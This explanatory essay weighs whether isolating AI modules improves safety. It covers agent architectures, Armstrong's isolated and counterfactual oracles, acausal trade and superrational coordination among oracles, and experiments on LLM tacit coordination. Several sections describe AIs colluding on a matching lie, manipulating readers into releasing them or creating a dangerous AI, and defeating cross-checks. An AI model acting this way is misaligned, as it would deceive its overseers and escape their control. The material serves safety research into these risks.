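# Are separate AI modules safer than a single system? The case for isolating modules and its limits

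## What modules, channels and isolation are

A modular AI system consists of several parts, called modules, each with its own task, inputs and outputs. An integrated system is an AI that developers train and run as a whole, without fixed boundaries between its functions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI from modules that developers train separately and prevent from exchanging information. They argue that people can check small parts more easily than one large system, and that modules without contact are less able to act together against their users. Others answer that useful modules have to exchange information, that modules in direct contact behave like one system, and that isolated modules can still fail or act alike.

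Programmers have long used this idea. The essay *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* points out that nearly all large programs consist of functions that interact only through selected inputs and outputs, which makes each function easier to read, reuse and test. For example, a function that sorts names receives a list and returns it in order, and it has no access to the payroll unless a programmer passes the payroll in. The language model behind ChatGPT is one very complicated function inside such a program, but nobody wrote its internals line by line.

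A channel is any route by which information passes from one module to another. A defined channel is one whose format people have fixed and whose contents they can read. Direct communication is exchange between modules that passes through neither a person nor a fixed program. Isolation means removing or narrowing channels, which developers can do during training, during use, or both.

### Weights, tokens and hidden states

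A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and sends on a new number, called its activation. The weights, also called parameters, hold everything the network has learned. A large language model has tens or hundreds of billions of them.

Training sets the network's weights. The developers' program runs the network on an example and computes a loss L, which measures how wrong the output was. For each weight w, it then computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Gradient training repeats this process over a very large number of examples.

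A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token in a text. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and each layer revises the list. These lists, called hidden states, carry the information the model is working with, but a person who prints them out sees only numbers. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats. The resulting text contains only a small part of the information in the hidden states.

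Developers use reinforcement learning for tasks that have no example answer to copy. The model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and gradient updates make the outputs from high-scoring attempts more probable. Much of this training is now used to build agents, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as a web search. A program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step.

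End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve the final result. No one specifies what the parts pass to each other, so they learn to pass whatever improves that result.

### One research assistant, built four ways

Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant which European countries have raised their retirement age since 2015, and what then happened to employment among people over sixty. Within the assistant, a planner breaks the question into pieces, a searcher finds laws and statistics, a writer drafts the answer, and a checker compares the draft with the sources.

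In the first build, one integrated model does everything, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025). The company trained a single model by reinforcement learning on whole research tasks, rewarding the final result, so that planning, perception and tool use developed together without role descriptions or workflow templates. The model takes an average of 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through this training. Such a model still plans and searches, but no boundary separates the two activities. Information passes between them as hidden states or as notes that the model writes for its own later use. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) explains that a single agent, unlike a team with preset roles, picks its next action from the context instead of following a fixed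 workflow.

The second build has four models, trained together. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained teams of language models for mathematics and for search in this way. The team attempts the same question N times, and each attempt i earns one reward Rⁱ for its final outcome. The usual method turns this into an "advantage",

Aⁱ = (Rⁱ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Say the team tries the retirement question eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then μ is 0.25, σ is about 0.43, and a successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, a failed one about −0.6. Every message that any member wrote in a successful attempt gets the same push upward, whoever deserved the credit. Feng and colleagues showed that this can make training unstable when members differ in how often they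 act and how well those attempts turn out. They replaced μ and σ with separate figures for each agent, computed over the steps where that agent was active, and the search team's average score improved by 15.2% over the usual method.

When the members have separate weights, each member's gradients update only its own model. Their training is still linked, because all of them learn from the team's result. If an odd abbreviation in the planner's message helps the searcher, training will favour it, and rewarding correct answers adds no incentive for messages that a person can follow.

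The third build uses four separately trained models that message each other freely. Anthropic's research system is close to this. A lead agent splits the user's question and creates subagents, which search in parallel and report back, and a further agent attaches citations. Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take in at one time. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone, though such teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. The weak point was coordination. When the subagents were given a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this as a general limit of teams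 that developers coordinate only by written instructions, because no learning signal teaches them to work together. A designer who is worried about modules cooperating too well might count this limit as an advantage.

In the fourth build, the four models never communicate. A person writes separate instructions for each one and combines the results by hand. This makes checking awkward because the checker cannot see the writer's draft. It can only answer the question independently and leave the person to compare the two answers. If the person pastes the draft into the checker's window, the models are no longer isolated, because the person has become a channel between them, though one who can read each message and refuse to pass it on.

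| Build | Weights | Training | What passes between the four jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated model | One set | One process | Hidden states and the model's own notes |
| Four models trained together | Usually four sets | Joint, on the team's result | Messages that training has shaped |
| Four separately trained models in contact | Four sets | Four processes | Messages the models write freely |
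| Four isolated models | Four sets | Four processes | Nothing, unless a person carries it |

### Separate in what respect?

"Separate" can mean three things here, and real systems often have one without the others.

Separate training means that the modules share no updates, but they may still share data or starting weights. Four developers could train four models without any contact and still use mostly the same web pages, or they could start from copies of the same trained model and adapt each to its job. Anyone who describes modules as separately trained therefore also needs to specify whether the data and the starting weights were separate.

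Separation in use is about which module receives what in the running system, and through which channel. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, built an assistant with almost exactly the four roles of the example. A verifier checks the plan and each package of evidence before the work moves on, using both fixed rules and a language model's judgement. The planner, researcher and verifier have separate instructions and inputs, but they all run on the same model, Qwen3-32B, with identical weights. The writer runs on a different model.

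Teams like those of Feng and colleagues can have the opposite arrangement, in which the agents have different weights but are trained on a shared reward. There are also designs in between. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes a search team in which each agent has its own reward. The planner is rewarded for a valid breakdown of the question, and the query rewriter for how relevant the retrieved pages are. In *Kimi K2.5*, by contrast, Moonshot AI trained one model to direct a swarm of agents, so the skill of coordinating also comes from training.

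Separation of knowledge means that one module lacks information that another has. The information may be missing from the module's weights, because its training data never contained it, or only from its context, because the relevant text was not included. The second is far easier to arrange. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which a planner divides a task among executors. Each executor receives its own piece and the outputs that piece depends on, but never the user's original request. The designers did this to keep the executors' reasoning simple, which also lets them use a smaller and cheaper model. An executor may still have learned a great deal about the subject in training, but it is not given the purpose of the work.

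### Modules that designers build and modules that form by themselves

In all four builds, the designers decided whether to have boundaries and where to put them. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) surveys designed modules inside neural networks and describes them by a few design choices, namely what each module computes, how a routing function selects modules for a given input, how the system merges their outputs, and whether the modules train jointly with the rest, one after another, or as later additions to a finished model. Developers know where such a module is and can update it without changing the other weights.

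Modules can also form inside a network whose designers planned none. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for them in the weights alone. They divided a network's neurons into twelve groups and asked, for each group, what share of its total connection strength leads outside the group. The sum of the twelve shares, which they call the n-cut, is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ),

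where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the strength of the connections from group Xᵢ to all other neurons and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections of its members. Zero would mean complete separation, and the sum cannot exceed twelve. Small image classifiers started at a little over ten before training, and training usually brought the figure down. In one experiment each image held two digits side by side. When the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so that the network could process the halves independently and combine them at the end, the groups stood out more clearly, relative to shuffled versions of the same weights, than when both halves showed the same digit.

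Strong connections within a group do not prove that the group has a particular function. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning) and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to the answer in each task. Tasks within a domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. When the researchers replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from an altered version of the problem, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, an old model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. Han and colleagues suggest that the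 separation forms because computations that share neurons disrupt one another, both when the model runs and when it learns. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) examines why the separation forms by following such groups of neurons through the earliest steps of training.

This is good evidence for specialisation, but rather weak evidence for boundaries. The groups lie largely in the same layers, and Han and colleagues expect the language neurons to prepare material for the reasoning neurons. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite older, less clear-cut results in which networks failed to reuse the same group of neurons for similar sub-tasks. The number of modules also depends on how many the researchers look for. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for ten modules found one for programming, and a search for twenty split it into several narrower ones. Finding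 a module that formed by itself also leaves its connections to the rest of the network intact.

*EMO* (2026) falls between the two kinds. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network with many interchangeable blocks of weights and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Its designers required all tokens in a document to use the same pool of blocks, but let training determine which subjects each pool served. The model performed as well as standard models of its type, and a small selection of its blocks still worked after the designers removed the rest.

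### What separation is meant to achieve

Four claims recur in arguments for keeping modules apart. The first is that isolated modules cannot coordinate a deception. For example, if nothing passes between a writing module and a checking module, they cannot arrange for one to invent a statistic and the other to let it through.

A second claim is that readable channels let a person inspect what passes between modules, such as the planner's instructions to the searcher, whereas nobody can yet inspect a hidden state in the same way. Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* gives a reason for this hope. Separate AIs would need some standardised language to talk to each other, while the modules of a single AI may have developed their own specialised signals. Ngo adds that this advantage depends on how much data the AIs are allowed to send each other, and that limiting the amount might make them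 easier to understand.

Advocates of isolation also say that a fault stays in the module where it began. *Modularity and assembly* draws here on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents and named the interconnectedness of a system's components as a main contributor to them. Anthropic's engineers saw faults spread in their own system, where one failed step could send agents down entirely different paths.

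The last of the four is that a part cannot misuse knowledge it lacks. A searcher that has never learned how its overseers test it has less information to use if it ever tries to evade the tests.

An opposing claim is that separation removes the context a module needs to recognise harm. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find out where a former partner now lives and when she is home alone. The planner splits the request into three searches, for a surname in a property register, the opening hours of a clinic and the timetable of an evening class. An executor that receives only the timetable search has no reason to refuse it.

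## Isolated oracles asked the same question

Splitting the request into pieces caused the trouble in the search for the former partner. An older proposal gives several isolated AIs the same whole question, and none of them can see the others' answers. These AIs are oracles, which can act on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, described the proposal in the early 2010s in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confining an AI far more intelligent than its builders.

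Confinement alone would not make such an AI safe, because its answers can influence the people who read them. Armstrong points to role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the confined AI. In three of five attempts he persuaded the other player to let him out, even though that player would have earned ten dollars by refusing. The paper therefore describes extra precautions, such as limiting what an oracle can say, shaping its motives, or checking its answers for signs of deception, for example by asking isolated oracles the same question.

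Each oracle can answer truthfully or lie, but a lie works only if all of them tell the same one. Armstrong reasons that oracles that differ a good deal, and do not know each other's motives, are unlikely to choose the same lie, so telling the truth may be their best option. But the paper calls such checks "probably too uncertain to rely on" and expects more from work on motives. Its longer companion, *Thinking inside the box*, which Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, critiques a range of control methods and finds that even an AI restricted to answering questions "presents considerable challenges".

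### How likely is a matching lie?

Suppose that N oracles all intend to lie, that the question has M plausible false answers, and that each oracle picks one of them at random, independently of the others. The first can pick anything, and each of the remaining N − 1 then has a chance of 1/M of picking the same. The chance that they all match is

(1/M)^(N−1) = M^(1−N).

If three isolated oracles each pick one of a hundred plausible lies at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 10,000. Adding a fourth oracle lowers it to 1 in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many lies a superintelligent oracle would find plausible.

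This result depends mostly on the assumption that the oracles choose their lies independently and at random. If each of N oracles independently picks lie i with probability pᵢ, the chance that they all match is the sum of pᵢ^N over all the lies, which rises quickly when one lie is popular. For example, if three oracles each pick the same obvious lie half of the time, all three pick it in one case out of eight.

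The risk is higher still when the oracles' choices are correlated. If three oracles each pick an obvious lie 10% of the time, independently, their answers match in about 1 case in 930. But if all three pick the obvious lie on the same 10% of questions, they match about 10% of the time, and adding more oracles of the same kind barely lowers that rate.

Armstrong's paper favours restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", because short answers leave less room for manipulation. But short answers also make lying oracles more likely to agree. If the truth is "yes", three lying oracles that choose at random between the other two answers will all match one time in four. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the only possible lie is "no", so they will always match. Comparing answers works best on questions with long or precise answers, but these also give an oracle the most room to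 manipulate its reader.

When the answers differ, the operator learns that at least one is wrong, but not which oracle gave it or whether that oracle lied. If three honest oracles each err independently on 5% of questions, about 14% of questions will get at least one wrong answer, and the operator will have to investigate every resulting disagreement. Taking the majority answer does not solve this, because two oracles that tell the same lie will outvote one honest oracle.

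Keeping the oracles ignorant of each other's motives is also hard. According to the same paper, a superintelligent oracle could infer a great deal from any question people ask it, and might well work out that similar oracles exist and what they want.

### Superrational coordination

The arithmetic treats the oracles' answers as independent, like rolls of dice, but an intelligent oracle could reason about what the others will do. In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) described how such reasoning might replace communication. He imagined a prize game in which twenty people who cannot contact one another each receive a letter offering a billion dollars. Anyone may ask for the money, but the sponsor pays only if exactly one person asks.

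All twenty are in the same position and, by assumption, reason equally well, so any argument that convinces one of them should convince the rest. "Ask" cannot be the right answer, because then everyone asks and nobody wins. "Don't ask" fails as well. What can work is a rule that everyone follows separately: roll a twenty-sided die and ask only if one particular number comes up. If each of N players asks with probability p, the chance that exactly one of them asks is

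N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1),

which is highest at p = 1/N. For twenty players it comes to 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, which gives each player a chance of just under 2% of winning the billion. As N grows, the 38% falls towards 1/e, about 37%.

Hofstadter calls reasoners superrational if they are rational, assume the others are rational, assume the others assume this too, and so on. In superrational coordination, parties act together without communicating because each reasons that similar parties will make the same choice.

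He applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, both earn $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But two players who are certain to choose alike can only earn $3 each or $1 each, so on this view they should cooperate.

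Hofstadter posed a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends by letter. Each friend made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57, and if everyone had defected, each would have earned $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice could not affect anybody else's. Hofstadter replied that two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. He thought a valid argument about the game must likewise lead every player to the same choice.

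The letters show how fragile this kind of coordination is when people are unsure of each other. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented another game in the book that shows this more clearly. Each of twenty players can push a button for a certain $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%, which requires each of them to do so with a probability of about 89%. With three players, about 32% is enough.

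Lying oracles would be in a similar position, because one honest answer would expose the others. This is a reason to ask more oracles, but it doesn't hold if they are so alike that they all lie or all tell the truth.

### Oracles that earn nothing when people read them

A different way to keep an oracle honest is to remove what it could gain from manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. In most cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally a random draw triggers an "erasure": an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits until events settle the question, and scores the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

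R = I_E · S(F, o).

F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it gets none for persuading readers to release it.

The drawback is that such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies, on the assumption that published forecasts influence investors. A company that would have made a profit of 6, for example, made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones.

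This design works poorly when operators ask several oracles the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle could foresee this, and its best answer would then be E(F | E₁), the expected value of F when its own answer is hidden but people may be acting on the second oracle's answer. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value when neither answer has any influence. The same problem arises when several counterfactual oracles answer at once, unless a single draw hides either all of their answers or none.

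### Two oracles that help each other

In late 2019, Armstrong argued against his own design in a series of posts. The forum page *Acausal Trade*, which lists two of them, defines acausal trade as an exchange in which each party predicts what the other wants and does it, even if they cannot contact each other. Armstrong worried that counterfactual oracles could trade this way in ways that harm the people using them.

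His game has two oracles, O₁ and O₂, that know each other's code. Each can send an honest message (x₁ or x₂) or a manipulative one (y₁ or y₂) that leads its readers to create a dangerous AI. Separate random draws erase O₁'s message and O₂'s message with small probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. If both messages are erased, nobody reads them, and the oracles earn the most for honest messages. If neither is erased, both oracles earn nothing.

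The danger arises when only one message is erased. Suppose the draw erases O₂'s message but people read O₁'s. If O₁ sent y₁, they create the dangerous AI, which then arranges events so that y₂ is the best-scoring answer O₂ could have given. This doesn't affect O₁'s reward. If the draws fall the other way, O₂ does the same for O₁. Each oracle thus helps the other when its own reward is not at stake and receives help when it is.

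For O₁ the manipulative message pays, given that O₂ also sends one, if

G > L · ε₂ / (1 − ε₂).

G is what O₁ gains by sending y₁ instead of x₁ when the dangerous AI controls the outcome, and L is what O₁ loses by doing so when both messages vanish. If ε₂ is 1%, G only has to exceed about a hundredth of L.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest prediction gets a reward of 0.8 in an undisturbed world, a manipulative message gets 1 in a world that the dangerous AI has arranged to fit it, and any message gets 0 in a world that does not fit it. The table shows O₁'s expected reward when its own message is erased, with ε₂ at 1%.

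| O₁ sends | If O₂ is honest | If O₂ is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Manipulative message | 0 | 0.99 |

Each oracle does best by matching the other, whether the other is honest or manipulative, but both earn more if both manipulate. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice, two oracles that expect honesty from each other have no reason to manipulate. The danger is that one of them manages to change what the other expects.

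An obvious precaution is to build oracles that follow causal decision theory. Such an agent compares the effects its possible actions would cause and treats everything else, including other agents' choices, as fixed. Armstrong accepts that two such oracles will not trade. But O₂ may belong to someone else and have a different design and weaker security.

Suppose O₂ follows functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. O₂ can then commit itself to y₂. O₁ reads O₂'s code, sees that y₂ is certain, and works out by purely causal reasoning that y₁ earns 0.99 and x₁ only 0.01. This works even if O₂ doesn't act first, as long as O₁ can predict what O₂ will do.

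The assumption that the oracles know each other's code matters a great deal, because programs with this knowledge can sometimes use proofs about each other to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's design, a proof of φ makes it cooperate, so the condition of the theorem holds, φ is provable, and both programs cooperate. A version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough. However, FairBot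 is a simple program, and it would be much harder to prove anything about an oracle with billions of learned weights.

An oracle could also reason its way to a dangerous answer without reading any code, by treating its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles have chosen. A comment in the discussion thread *Oracle paper* imagines an oracle reasoning that if it gives a dangerous answer, similar oracles have probably already done so, and that one of their answers may already have led someone to free it in the moments before it shuts down.

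Philosophers dispute whether this kind of reasoning is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a puzzle where a person can see two boxes of money and may take one or both. Almost all who take just one leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still holds that taking both is rational, because anyone standing in front of the boxes gets $1,000 more that way. Functional decision theory recommends taking one. The safety of oracles depends less on which side is right than on how an oracle would reason.

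The problem can also arise without any clever reasoning by the oracles. Suppose several companies each train a counterfactual oracle to predict the same share price, each with its own random draw. When one company's draw hides its oracle's forecast, the other forecasts are still public and move the price. Training then rewards each oracle for fitting a market that the others have influenced, and over time they may all drift towards forecasts that help make themselves true. A shared draw would prevent this, but it would not fully answer Armstrong's objection, because an oracle that merely suspects there are others outside the arrangement could still try to trade with them.

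### A repair and its defects

Armstrong's fix is an oracle that reasons in two steps. It first predicts, as in functional decision theory, what the rest of the world would do if its own output were some fixed default, such as a blank message. It then takes that prediction as given and picks the best reply by causal reasoning. If r₁ and r₂ stand for the two oracles' best replies and a is the default, O₁ sends r₁(r₂(a)). A blank message from O₁ creates no dangerous AI, so O₂ gains nothing from y₂ and its best reply is x₂. O₁'s best reply to x₂ is x₁, so it sends x₁ and the trade does not happen.

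Armstrong lists several weaknesses. If O₂ sends y₂ no matter what, the two steps lead O₁ to y₁, so O₂ gains by appearing inflexible. The repaired oracle has to detect this, and also detect when another AI has built O₂ to be inflexible. It also falsely assumes that O₂ responds to the blank message, whereas a capable O₂ would respond to what O₁ actually sends.

The rule works poorly outside this one job. It defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of itself. An agent that follows it would therefore have reason to design successors that follow a different rule, and developers would have to make sure that neither training nor self-modification had removed the original rule.

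The oracle must also know which oracle it is. An agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or a simulation has reason to ask what policy would be best for all its copies. Even a causal reasoner then starts to behave superrationally. Armstrong suggests telling the oracle to answer as the one in this box, at this time. A reader objected that this would not constrain a model that has learned from examples how to answer questions, because any simulation could contain the same instruction.

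This all assumes that developers can choose how an oracle makes decisions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats the choice of decision theory as one of several ways to make an oracle ignore the consequences of its answers, alongside counterfactual questions and short time horizons. With today's language models, developers largely can't make that choice. Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more, which counts an agent's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. If that trend continues, training will by default produce oracles that are more open to these trades.

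### Why answering in turn is worse

Everything so far concerns oracles that cannot see each other's answers. If one oracle sees what another wrote, there is a channel between them, and they can collude without superrational reasoning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list that people consider safe. In their example, the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is harmless alone, but together they could form a message that leads people to release both oracles. This is safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half, and shut down the first oracle, before they start the second.

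In later posts, Armstrong considers a case in which the first oracle knows that the second will see its output, and in which z₁ followed by z₂ would produce a dangerous AI that rewards them both. An ordinary causal reasoner will send z₁, because doing so causes the second oracle to complete the message with z₂. Splitting the message among more oracles does not prevent this, as long as the reward arrives in time for all of them. When the oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation, sending z₁ does not cause the other oracle to send z₂, and two causal reasoners have no way to agree on the message. Armstrong's verdicts for low-bandwidth oracles are as follows.

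| How the oracles decide | All at once, in isolation | In turn, seeing earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Safe | Dangerous |
| Functional decision theory | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Causal decision theory and Armstrong's repair, mixed | Safe | Dangerous |

Counterfactual oracles do not fail this way, because they get no reward in the world where people read the combined message. They can still fail when their prediction periods overlap. Suppose an oracle predicts a value two days ahead, and a dangerous AI is due to appear tomorrow. That AI could reward the oracle for a message that leads people to create such an AI sooner. The AI that now appears sooner can reward an oracle that answered a day earlier for doing the same, and this chain can continue back through any series of oracles with overlapping prediction periods. Armstrong's remedies include predicting only a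 few minutes ahead and agreeing on a date that no oracle's prediction may cross, since a single gap breaks the chain.

Asking isolated oracles the same question one after another is harmless as long as nothing about the earlier answers reaches the later oracles. As with the isolated research assistant, the operator can leak this information, for instance by asking the second oracle whether it is sure the answer is not 1987 after the first has answered 1987.

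### Tests of coordination without communication

Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can coordinate without communicating. The simplest tests are matching games, in which players win if they independently give the same answer. People often win by choosing what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, answers that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Oracles that need to agree on a lie are also playing a matching game, but one in which the truth is a focal point, and often the strongest.

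In the small experiment *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five reasoning models from different companies answered 75 prompts, such as "A number between 1 and 10" or "A surprising word", and each earned a point for every other model whose answer matched its own exactly. The models often gave the same answer. One reader objected in the discussion that this was shared bias, not mutual reasoning. The models' written reasoning does include guesses about what other AIs would say, but the experiment had no control, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

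A larger study has such a control. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than twenty models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under one instruction the player simply picked an option. Under another the player guessed what someone else would pick, and under a third the player tried to coordinate. The measure was the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer,

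CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. It is the same quantity as the chance of a matching lie for N = 2, estimated from real choices.

When asked only to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. This partly supports the sceptical reader, because much of the agreement was already present when the models were only asked to pick. More reasoning did not help. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced elaborate arguments and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Models from the same family matched considerably more often than mixed groups.

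These findings suggest that oracles are less likely to match on a lie if they come from different model families and each gets the options in a different order. However, Aharon and colleagues found that changing one line of the prompt to ask for the option most culturally relevant to humans greatly improved coordination in mixed groups. The main results come from open-weight models such as Llama 3 and GPT-oss, so they provide little evidence of how well the strongest current models could coordinate.

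Matching games test whether models can find the same answer, but Armstrong's objection also requires an AI to count on similar AIs to choose as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

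Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often arguing on causal grounds that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated above that level. Each figure is based on only ten samples.

Superrational arguments became more common in the models' written reasoning as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the traces, while concern for the common good was mostly absent. These models cooperated because they concluded that cooperating would benefit them, which is also the motive in Armstrong's game. But Kundu and colleagues found that some models responded just as readily to scores made of random noise, and that three of them cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. That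 looks more like a reaction to the word "similarity" than a careful inference about another mind. Concealing how alike the oracles are may therefore not be enough to stop them from cooperating.

These games are only weak evidence about whether isolated oracles would lie. The researchers described the game and its payoffs to the models, whereas isolated oracles would have to work out for themselves that there was a game and who else was in it. None of the tests rewarded the models for deceiving a user or penalized them for getting caught.

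Group size is where the experiments come closest to the original proposal. Cooperation became much harder for the models with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues also give a formula that helps to explain this. If b is the probability that another player changes its choice along with one's own, the loss from imperfect similarity, measured against the best common choice, is at most

R · (1 − b^(n−1)),

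where n is the number of players and R is the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs. The term b^(n−1) is the chance that all the others follow, if each does so independently. At b = 0.9 it is 81% for three players and about 14% for twenty. Exact copies have b = 1, and for them the number of players makes no difference.

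## Specialised AI services joined by defined channels

Isolated oracles can check one another, but they cannot work together on a task, because nothing passes between them. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed modules that work together through channels that people define, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler argued that developers could get the abilities of a single superhuman agent from a large collection of specialised systems, each with a limited job. Many writers on AI risk had pictured such an agent as a general-purpose system that improves itself until it outperforms people at everything.

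### What a service is

Drexler describes a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a narrower definition, in which a service performs a particular task with limits on its results, resources and time.

Drexler's standard example is translation. A translator takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and law, but its training rewards only good translations at low cost, so he expects it to use that knowledge only for translating. Resisting shutdown or acquiring more computers would not improve the sentence it is working on. Shah compares this to vehicle design, where optimising for speed produces a racing car and optimising for carrying passengers produces a bus,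 but neither produces a vehicle that is good at everything.

Services also don't have to learn while they work. Developers can release a fixed version, pool the experience of all its copies, and train the next version centrally, so that the version they tested is the one people use. Shah doubts that this covers the worrying cases, because a system with an external memory can learn or plan while it runs, even if its weights never change.

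### How services cover new tasks

A collection of narrow services would leave some tasks uncovered. Drexler fills these gaps by treating the creation of a new service as one more task for services to perform. Some services interpret what a client wants, while others propose a design, train a system, test it and monitor it in use. Progress can then speed up without any system rewriting itself, because improved services help to build better ones.

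To match tasks with services, he imagines a space of many dimensions in which every task and every service is a vector and similar ones lie close together. A program can measure how well service s fits task t by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

which is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for unrelated pairs. If no existing service is near enough, the program passes the task to a slower service that trains a new one, and behind that to a still slower one that does research. The search itself is ordinary technology. The retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

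On larger jobs, services hand work to one another. In Drexler's example of engineering design, one service talks with the customer and writes a rough description, and another turns it into a formal specification. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, and a library stores old designs for reuse. Drexler argues that any AI that designs aircraft has to perform all these steps, and that combining them in a single system only hides them.

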